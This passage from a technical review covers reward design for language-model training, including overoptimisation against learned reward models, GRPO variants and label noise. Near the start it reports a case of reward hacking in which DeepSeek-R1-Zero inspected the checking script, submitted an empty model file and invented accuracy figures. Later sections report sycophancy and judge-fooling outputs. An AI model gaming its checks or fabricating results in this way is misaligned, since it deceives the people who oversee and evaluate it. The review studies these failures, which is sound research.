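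DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but was then trained only with reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never opened the trained prediction model. It then submitted an empty model file and made up plausible accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure.

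Thaman warns that the two models differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 may take fewer shortcuts because of the examples it was trained to imitate, and an outcome reward may have done little to create the other model's shortcuts.

Among the other 11 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also tended to exploit more than others from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, had a rate of 0.9%, compared with 11.8% for o3. However, the models also differ in ability and training data. Extensive reinforcement learning doesn't make exploits inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had none on the standard tasks, though they had rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions.

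Changes to the environment also had a large effect. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the evaluation code and checked individual steps more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. A developer can therefore prevent many shortcuts without rewarding honesty, provided someone has anticipated them.

### Honesty and safety under either reward

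If annotators like responses that agree with them, RLHF can teach a policy to endorse a user's mistake, so human preferences don't guarantee honesty. An exact-match reward would penalise that mistake on any question with a reference answer. Damani and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues that found overconfidence after RLHF, so that problem isn't unique to verifiable rewards.

Evidence also suggests that RLVR leaves some safety behavior intact. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5 models before and after further training and used another model to judge the responses. The rate of harmful responses was 3.2 points lower on average after RLVR on mathematics or code, and 24.8 points higher after supervised training on examples of reasoning. Supervised training on reasoning also did harm in *Does Reasoning Preserve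 Alignment?* (2026), where toxicity in response to non-toxic prompts rose from 13.5% to 40.9%.

Much of the average improvement under RLVR came from a mathematics model that started out very unsafe. Its rate of harmful responses to a set of 1,000 harmful prompts fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one version of the training and to 38.0% in another. But the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had the lowest starting rate on those prompts. These tests measure responses to harmful requests, so they don't contradict the findings that RLVR makes models less willing to admit ignorance.

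Cho and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect little change in safety. If safe and unsafe responses to a prompt are equally likely to earn the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty leaves the share of safe responses unchanged. An answer check doesn't directly reward complying with a harmful request.

This argument treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one task can change its behavior on others. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, training with the reward on HotpotQA made calibration worse on six datasets that were not part of that training.

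## What changes when a model is optimised against a learned reward model?

A reward model stops changing once its own training ends, so it makes the same error every time it scores the same response. If it overrates answers that open with a compliment, it does so throughout the policy's training. An answer checker's random mistakes largely cancel out over many samples, but this error raises the reward every time, so the policy learns to open with compliments.

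Strong optimisation also pushes the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) calls this a decision-dependent error, because changes in the policy determine where the reward model must extrapolate. Exact match is less prone to this error because an answer of 77 equals a reference of 77 however much the policy has changed, although the policy can still drift into formats that the checker misreads.

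### The gold reward model experiments

Finding the point where a policy starts getting worse requires measuring its true reward throughout training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and had been built by OpenAI for InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

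The experiments used either reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. Instead, n responses are sampled from the policy and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, counted from zero at the start:

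Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the loss that builds up with distance. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope reaches zero when ln d = 1.5, so the curve peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

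| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

At a divergence of 148, the policy is no better than when training began.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the divergence is d² = 6.25. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point.

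Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than a smaller one because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL of 20 represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

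Simple noise in the proxy score would not explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. On average, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score.

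Gao and colleagues inferred from the shape of the curves that the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy learned from, but they did not test this separately. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, even after extra length stops helping.

If extrapolation is the cause, collecting comparisons of the policy's new responses should help. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training in k rounds, each with a new reward model, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round sum to d. The gold reward becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k). In the example, at d = 4.5, it is 1.79 with one reward model and 3.04 with two in succession. The formula can't hold for many short rounds, because it is unreliable at the small distances each round would cover.

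### How well a gold model stands in for people

A gold model scores answers consistently at any stage of training, but it is still a reward model. The gold and proxy models in these experiments shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models may prevent the results from applying to people. For example, if both models overrate long answers, the gold score keeps rising even after the answers have become too long for human readers, and the experiment understates how much the answers have worsened.

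The design also omits errors in the labels. A person may choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted, and a proxy that predicted such choices perfectly would still be wrong. Gao and colleagues add that their models, which belonged to the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They advise caution in applying the formulas to more capable systems, which now include every leading model.

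One way around the problem is to use a task with known answers and withhold them from the optimiser. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) did this with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. A learned reward model picked the responses, which were then checked against the correct answers. Accuracy rose with the number of samples and then declined. Correct answers supply the true reward, so this is strong evidence that the rise and fall isn't an artefact of gold models. But the task is narrow, and a developer can't infer from the result where the peak lies for advice or essays.

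### The same curve with newer methods

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, paired GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model, both now standard. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for three epochs, or passes through the training prompts. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response to 805 general prompts with one of its own. The policy's length-corrected win rate peaked before the third epoch and then fell to 41.9%.

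Umer and colleagues blame reward models that reduce quality to one number. Their own model compares responses along three dimensions, which also lets it represent cyclic preferences. Training standardises the advantages within each dimension before adding them, so that a policy can't win by exaggerating just one. The win rate reached 56.5% at the third epoch, compared with 44.2% for a version with one dimension.

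Even this reward could be exploited. The 56.5% depended partly on a monitor that shifts weight away from any dimension that begins to dominate. Without the monitor, results were 3.7 points lower at the third epoch and 8.7 points lower at the fifth, because quality declined in those runs. These results come from one base model and an automated judge. They also track quality by epoch rather than KL divergence, so they confirm the rise and fall but don't test Gao's formula.

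Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO also have this problem, even though they train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The policy then contains an implicit reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. The comparisons constrain this reward only for the responses they contain, so while the policy learns to favour the better response in each pair, it can also shift probability to responses that no one has compared.

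*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure the win rates of policies at different distances from the reference model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did.

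A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict, but this may not make it harder to fool. The fine-tuned verifier that accepted "{" as an answer in the experiments by Huang and colleagues also wrote out its reasoning. That was one verifier on questions with known answers, so it can't show how soon a policy would overoptimise such a reward in open-ended writing.

### Imperfect rewards that do no harm

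A reward model can score every response wrongly without causing any decline in the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy still ranks responses correctly, so picking the highest-scoring response always helps. The harm from optimisation depends on which responses the reward model gets wrong.

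Suppose that when a reward model ranks a policy's responses, the bottom half are bad, the next 49% are good, and the top 1% are gibberish that it badly overrates. Best-of-n returns a good response if no sample is gibberish and at least one is good, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance of a good response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

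Every row uses the same reward model. An error that affects one response in a hundred hardly matters with six samples but ruins the result with 256. If the 1% of responses that the reward model scores highest were excellent instead, more samples would always help.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-n and some related methods, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", which is misleading because it also allows steady improvement. Under their assumptions, the theorem also covers the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, but real training runs are less orderly.

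True quality can also stay the same while the proxy score rises. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

When the curve does have a peak, the aim is to stop near it. Khalaf and colleagues estimate the best number of samples from a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores, so a developer still needs some trustworthy judgments. Another approach is pessimism, which means allowing for error in the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* used a form of pessimism to choose among responses, and accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as the number of samples grew.

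Too much pessimism about the reward model's errors can hurt performance. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested a method that maximises the reward under the worst plausible error in the reward model. Its reward, again scored by a gold model, peaked at 0.79, below PPO at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27. They reached 1.43 by instead minimising regret, which is the gap between the policy and the best possible policy under the same plausible reward. In practice, this adds a bonus for responses that have high proxy scores but are still improbable under the policy.

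### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of responses it ranks in the right order. In training, the distance between the scores matters too. A reward model that scores a policy's best response 0.52 and its worst 0.50 may rank every pair correctly and still push the policy only weakly towards better responses.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on training time that depends on reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward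 as well as the proxy.

For exact match, the variance of the reward on a problem is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when the policy solves the problem half the time, and about 0.001 when it succeeds once in 1,000 tries. The variance depends only on the success rate because right and wrong answers always differ by one point.

With a learned reward, the variance also depends on how far apart the scores are. If half the responses score 0.50 and half 0.52, the variance is 0.0001, the same as exact match gives on a problem the policy solves once in 10,000 tries.

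Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold without adding any information. On that scale, variance is low when a reward model sharply separates good responses from terrible ones but the policy never writes terrible ones. The same reward model can therefore be effective for training one policy but not another.

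GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.50 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1. But this also magnifies score differences between equally good responses, and those differences may be arbitrary. Razin and colleagues report that their predictions held in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, including training with GRPO.

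Their most extreme theorem compares a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly with one that ranks almost none correctly. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, training against the second can raise the true reward much faster. The second model's accuracy can be as low as 2/N, where N is the number of possible responses, which is what it gets if it ranks one response correctly against all the others and gets every other pair wrong. If that one response is good and the reward model scores it far above the rest, the policy learns to produce it.

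In experiments, training on a proxy reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward because the proxy had a higher variance. However, variance only affects the speed of training, so a reward model that separates responses widely but favours the wrong ones leads to overoptimisation sooner.

### Noise in the comparisons

Independent annotator errors tend to average out when a reward model fits many thousands of comparisons. Any errors that remain become part of the fixed reward function the policy optimises.

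Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much the comparisons can help. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. In one set of experiments, the labels always followed the gold score. In another, the researchers drew each label at random using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly in pairs with similar scores.

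In theory, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K exceeds about ln M, a policy trained with few comparisons gains nothing from diverging further and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by 40%.

This pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured peaks with clean labels and 95% to 96% with noisy ones, though ln M without the square root fit about as well for the smallest proxy. The returns to more data therefore kept the same shape with noisy labels, although in the theory noise lowers the gain that a method is guaranteed to achieve. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, so they did not train a policy.

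Direct alignment methods have no separate reward model to smooth out labelling errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses DPO and two related methods when a share ε of the comparisons is reversed at random. For preferences that are hard to tell apart, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where 1 − 2ε is Youden's J for a checker that errs equally in both directions. Training needs about four times as many comparisons when a quarter of the labels are reversed, and about 25 times as many when 40% are.

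How much noise a policy tolerates also depends on how differently the model represents the two sides of a preference. Im and Li measured this as the distance between the average internal representations of positive and negative examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic about AI behavior. Accuracy held up as noise increased for statements about bargaining with distant agents, where the distance was 18.3, but began to fall much sooner for statements about removing safety precautions, where it was 5.1.

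Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in a popular human-preference dataset are wrong. Their accuracy figures measure how often the trained policy favors the right response in new pairs, not whether it writes better responses, which is harder to test. Both studies assume that labeling errors are independent, so they don't cover biases that annotators share.

### Why learning a reward first can help

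Training in two steps, first the reward model and then the policy, often gives better results than direct methods. In principle, direct methods seem to have an advantage, because a reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new responses from the policy adds none.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared offline and online training on summarising posts, keeping everything else as equal as possible. The offline version applied DPO to the original comparisons. For the online version, the researchers first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. GPT-4o judged the final summaries against ones written by people.

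| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO after imitation | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO after imitation and one pass of offline DPO used the same number of training steps, the same human labels and the same loss, so none of these explains the difference between them. Reward variance can't explain it either, because DPO uses only which summary ranked higher, not the scores.

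The paper proves that training against a learned reward model and offline DPO should reach the same result if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of preferences and training is perfect. Its favored explanation for the gap between them is that judging is simpler than writing. A rule that recognises good summaries may be simple enough to learn from a modest number of comparisons, while a policy that writes them is much more complex. Fitting the reward model first narrows the search to policies that do best under some simple rule. Offline DPO uses the same data to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons by accident.

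Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, summarise another explanation, based on coverage. Offline methods need comparisons that cover the responses any policy might produce. Online methods need coverage only of the best policy's responses, since they can generate and score new responses during training. The two explanations are compatible. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* presents evidence that none of several alternatives explains the whole gap, but it doesn't rule out that they contribute.

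The advantage of learning a reward first also depends on when training stops. In the experiments by Umer and colleagues, GRPO with the larger Bradley–Terry reward model scored 41.9% after three epochs. DPO and SimPO, which do not use a reward model, scored 40.3% and 44.7%. GRPO had already peaked by then, so stopping earlier might have put it ahead of both.

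## Which findings about training methods carry over to learned rewards?

Much of the current advice on reinforcement learning for language models comes from experiments with exact-match rewards. Whether a piece of advice also applies to a reward model depends on why it worked in those experiments.

Some findings depend only on how the algorithm turns scores into updates, so they should carry over to learned rewards unchanged. Others depend on the reward having only two values, and these can fail when scores vary continuously, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. A third group requires the reward to stay accurate as the policy changes, which is roughly true of an answer check but not of a reward model. A finding can depend on more than one of these conditions. This grouping is based on reasoning about how the methods work, so a direct experiment should override it.

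The relation between the advantages calculated by Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) carries over to learned rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean from each score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO instead subtracts the average of the other scores in the group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages are always G/(G − 1) times those of Dr. GRPO, where G is the group size. For example, if three responses have scores of 0.3, 1.1 and −2.4, the best one gets an advantage of 1.43 under Dr. GRPO and 2.15 under RLOO, which is 3/2 as much. The proof uses only averages and subtraction, so it holds for any reward.

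GRPO's length bias also comes from the update rule. The original algorithm divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.77, the update therefore discourages each token ten times as strongly if the answer has 100 tokens as it would if the answer had 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* warns that this may make incorrect responses progressively longer. The arithmetic is the same for a response that a reward model scores below average, although any bias towards length in the reward model would add to the effect.

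### Dropping the KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now train without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system built on GRPO, has no KL term in its objective. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the omission as a way to promote exploration, but warns that without the penalty the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

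*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that plain PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty was enough to keep improving benchmark scores. Its 32-billion-parameter model beat a DeepSeek-R1-Zero model built on the same base, in a tenth of the training steps. So large gains don't require the penalty, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the better performance to removing it.

In theory, a KL penalty limits how accurate a policy can become under exact match. In the earlier example, a policy that began with three correct answers in eight could reach only 82% accuracy with β at 0.5. Removing the penalty removes that limit, and if the check stays accurate, the reward does not become less reliable as the policy moves further from the reference model. With a reward model, removing the penalty moves the policy towards responses that the reward model is more likely to score incorrectly.

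In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the change with different kinds of reward, training Qwen2.5 models with a version of GRPO. On GSM8K, the reward was either exact match plus a format reward, or a 1-to-5 score from a small judge model that could see the correct answer. For general instructions, they used prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset and a reward model trained on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences. The GSM8K rows show accuracy, and the AlpacaFarm rows show how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

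| Reward and task | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact match, GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model, GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model, GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
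| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty hurt or made no difference under exact match, and it helped in all five comparisons with a learned scorer. The GSM8K rows are the most informative because they use the same problems and starting models for both kinds of reward. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The smaller model filled its responses with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge scored highly even though it was given the correct answer.

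These are small models, and some of the effect sizes in the table depend on tuning. A weak enough KL penalty is the same as none, so the eight-point loss under exact match reflects the penalty strength that Ackermann and colleagues chose. On AlpacaFarm they searched for the best strength, which favored the penalty because training without one has no strength to tune. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both the preferences and the verdicts on AlpacaFarm, so the win rates don't measure what people think.

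Ackermann and colleagues stopped their AlpacaFarm runs early, using the win rate on training prompts to decide when, and a KL penalty still added four to nine points. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, which would make it unnecessary for anyone who stops in time.

The method in the last column of the table restrains training differently, by penalising the size of the gradient. This steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. The idea is that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a broad peak that is also wrong. Still, the method did best in every row, including those with exact match.

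A gradient penalty can still help when the reward is exact match. In a longer run on MATH with no penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, it rose to 16.2%. The decline is better described as an optimization failure, in which training favored the easier problems. Ackermann and colleagues call it a form of reward hacking, but the reward was scoring those answers correctly.

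They also tried resetting the reference model to the current policy at intervals. In theory, if each round reaches the ideal solution of the KL objective, i rounds with penalty β are equivalent to one round with penalty β/i. In practice, no fixed penalty matched the results of resetting, so formulas for the ideal policy do not reliably predict the effect of a training change. On a summarisation task scored by a gold reward model, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%.

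Another substitute for the KL penalty is to build the reference model into the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that its method, which calibrates the reward against the reference model, still reduced reward hacking with β set to zero. The reference model continues to restrain the policy in that setup, but through the reward. The advice to drop the KL penalty does not carry over to reward models unless something else restrains the policy.

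### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Suppose a reward model scores eight equally good responses to one prompt at 2.01, 2.03, 1.98, 2.00, 1.97, 2.02, 1.99 and 2.00, and that the differences are pure noise. The standard deviation is about 0.019. GRPO divides by it, so the response scored 2.03 gets an advantage of +1.60 and the one scored 1.97 gets −1.60. Both are larger in magnitude than the +1.29 that a correct answer gets when three in eight are correct. Exact match would give all eight responses the same reward, so none of them would affect the policy.

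Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the general case. They treat each score as the response's true quality f plus noise with variance τ². Division gives every group's advantages a variance of 1, and the share of it that comes from noise is

τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

If the standard deviation of quality within a group is ten times that of the noise, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores. It accounts for 50% if the two standard deviations are equal, and 100% if all the responses are equally good. When advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, a group with small score differences gets small advantages, so it has little influence on the policy.

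*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated update. For a fixed amount of noise, halving the variance of the rewards doubles the bound. The bound is zero when there is no noise, which is nearly the case with an accurate answer check.

Exact match also limits the distortion because its standard deviation can't vary much. In a group of eight with at least one correct and one wrong response, it lies between 0.33 and 0.50. As *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out, division therefore changes the relative weight of two problems by a factor of at most 1.51. (In a group of 64, the factor can reach about 4.)

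That limit disappears with fractional rewards, even when no neural network produces them. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* studied recommendations, with a reward based on the share of people who had named an item. If one list in a group of eight earns 1/40 and the others earn nothing, the successful list gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named its item. One model trained this way became unstable after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the method also controlled length, so the instability is a worst case.

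Li and colleagues tested removing the division under both kinds of reward. For mathematics, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems with Math-Verify as the checker. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 23.4% with division and 23.5% without. For conversation, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. The gains were 3.5 and 5.3 points when they multiplied the reward by two different measures of diversity.

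Besides the reward, the two experiments differ in their starting models and prompts, and the conversation runs had a small KL penalty while the mathematics runs had none. The evidence still agrees with the noise calculation, and the repeated gain makes luck a less likely explanation. The finding that division hardly matters seems to depend on the binary reward, so it should not be expected to hold for a reward model.

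### Using ranks instead of scores

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) change GRPO in nearly the opposite direction by discarding the size of score differences. They argue that the order of a reward model's scores is more reliable than the distances between them, because reward models learn from comparisons. The best response in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. For eight responses, the advantages are ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29.

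Using ranks instead of scores can help when one score is extreme. Suppose seven responses score from 1.0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1, and an eighth scores −6. GRPO gives the seven good responses advantages between +0.25 and +0.50, so training hardly distinguishes them. With ranks, their advantages range from −1.43 to +2.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses to each of 128 prompts per step. The tasks were summarising posts, holding conversations and following instructions, and the rewards came from two public reward models. GPT-5 compared summaries and conversational responses from GOPO and GRPO after the same number of steps, using five criteria and a majority vote. GOPO's win rate was mostly between 50% and 60%. For the largest model, it ranged from 52% to 61% on summaries and from 46% to 59% in conversation. GOPO also reached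 GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

GOPO's reward may rise faster partly because its updates are larger. With ranks, the average squared advantage for a group of size G is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), which is 1.71 for a group of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. GOPO therefore tends to move the policy further in each step at the same learning rate, and Choi and colleagues found that its KL divergence rose faster. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would separate the benefit of ranks from that of larger steps.

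Ranks don't solve the noise problem either. In the group of eight equally good responses, the one that happens to score highest would get +2 instead of +1.60. GOPO suits a reward model that ranks responses reliably but whose scale is unreliable, while removing the division suits one whose small score differences are mostly noise. No direct comparison of the two methods was found, and their gains over GRPO don't establish which kind of error is more common.

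Division and ranking both go wrong when the size of a reward difference matters. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two responses to the same prompt forecast 80% and 90%. Each response's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The 90% forecast scores 0.12 higher when the event happens and 0.69 lower when it doesn't, so the 80% forecast does better on average. But with only these two responses in the group, division turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower into −1, which gives the 90% forecast an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2, or +0.6. Ranking would also favor the 90% forecast, because it scores higher four times in five.

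*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this bias in GRPO. Models trained to predict random outcomes became overconfident, and removing the division by the standard deviation of rewards kept them calibrated. An exact formula computed the reward, which again suggests that continuous reward values cause the bias.

### Discarding groups with identical rewards

Under GRPO, a group of responses contributes no signal if all of them are right or all of them are wrong. *DAPO* therefore keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), the software samples extra prompts and filters out the uninformative ones until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful prompts steady from step to step.

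The filter requires extra sampling. If the policy solves each problem 90% of the time, filling a batch with 32 mixed groups of eight requires sampling about 56 groups on average. At a success rate of one in 1,000, it would take about 4,000. DAPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO, but it combined the filter with several other changes, so that result doesn't measure the filter's contribution.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the three algorithms as different ways of handling the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO drops the groups where it is zero. With continuous scores, the standard deviation is almost never exactly zero, so DAPO's filter would keep nearly every group, including the group of eight equally good responses whose scores differ only by noise.

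The DAPO objective includes a condition that decides whether to keep a group of answers by counting only the correct ones. DAPO's own reward also includes a term for excessive length, so eight correct answers can have different total rewards. The condition drops this group even though its advantages are not all zero. For an essay or a story, the condition has no meaning. *Writing-Zero* (2025) deals with such writing tasks but still states the condition in its original form, as a count of answers equivalent to a reference.

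The nearest substitute would be to drop groups whose scores vary by less than some threshold. But reward models differ in scale, so each would need its own threshold. Low variation can also mean either that the responses are equally good or that the reward model fails to distinguish between them. In the second case, the discarded prompts may be the ones where better human judgments would help most. Converting scores to pass or fail would make the original filter usable again, but would ignore differences among the responses that pass. No direct comparison was found between any of these options and an unfiltered run with a reward model.

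### Correcting for known error rates

Random checker errors multiply the training signal by J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. A developer who knows both rates can try to undo the damage. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each observed reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

AceMath-7B-RM, one of the reward models used, had a measured false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J = 0.588. The corrected reward is the original reward (1 for an accepted response, 0 for a rejected one) minus the false-positive rate, divided by J. An accepted response therefore gets 0.98/0.588, or 1.67, and a rejected one gets −0.02/0.588, or −0.03. Correct responses then receive an average reward of exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

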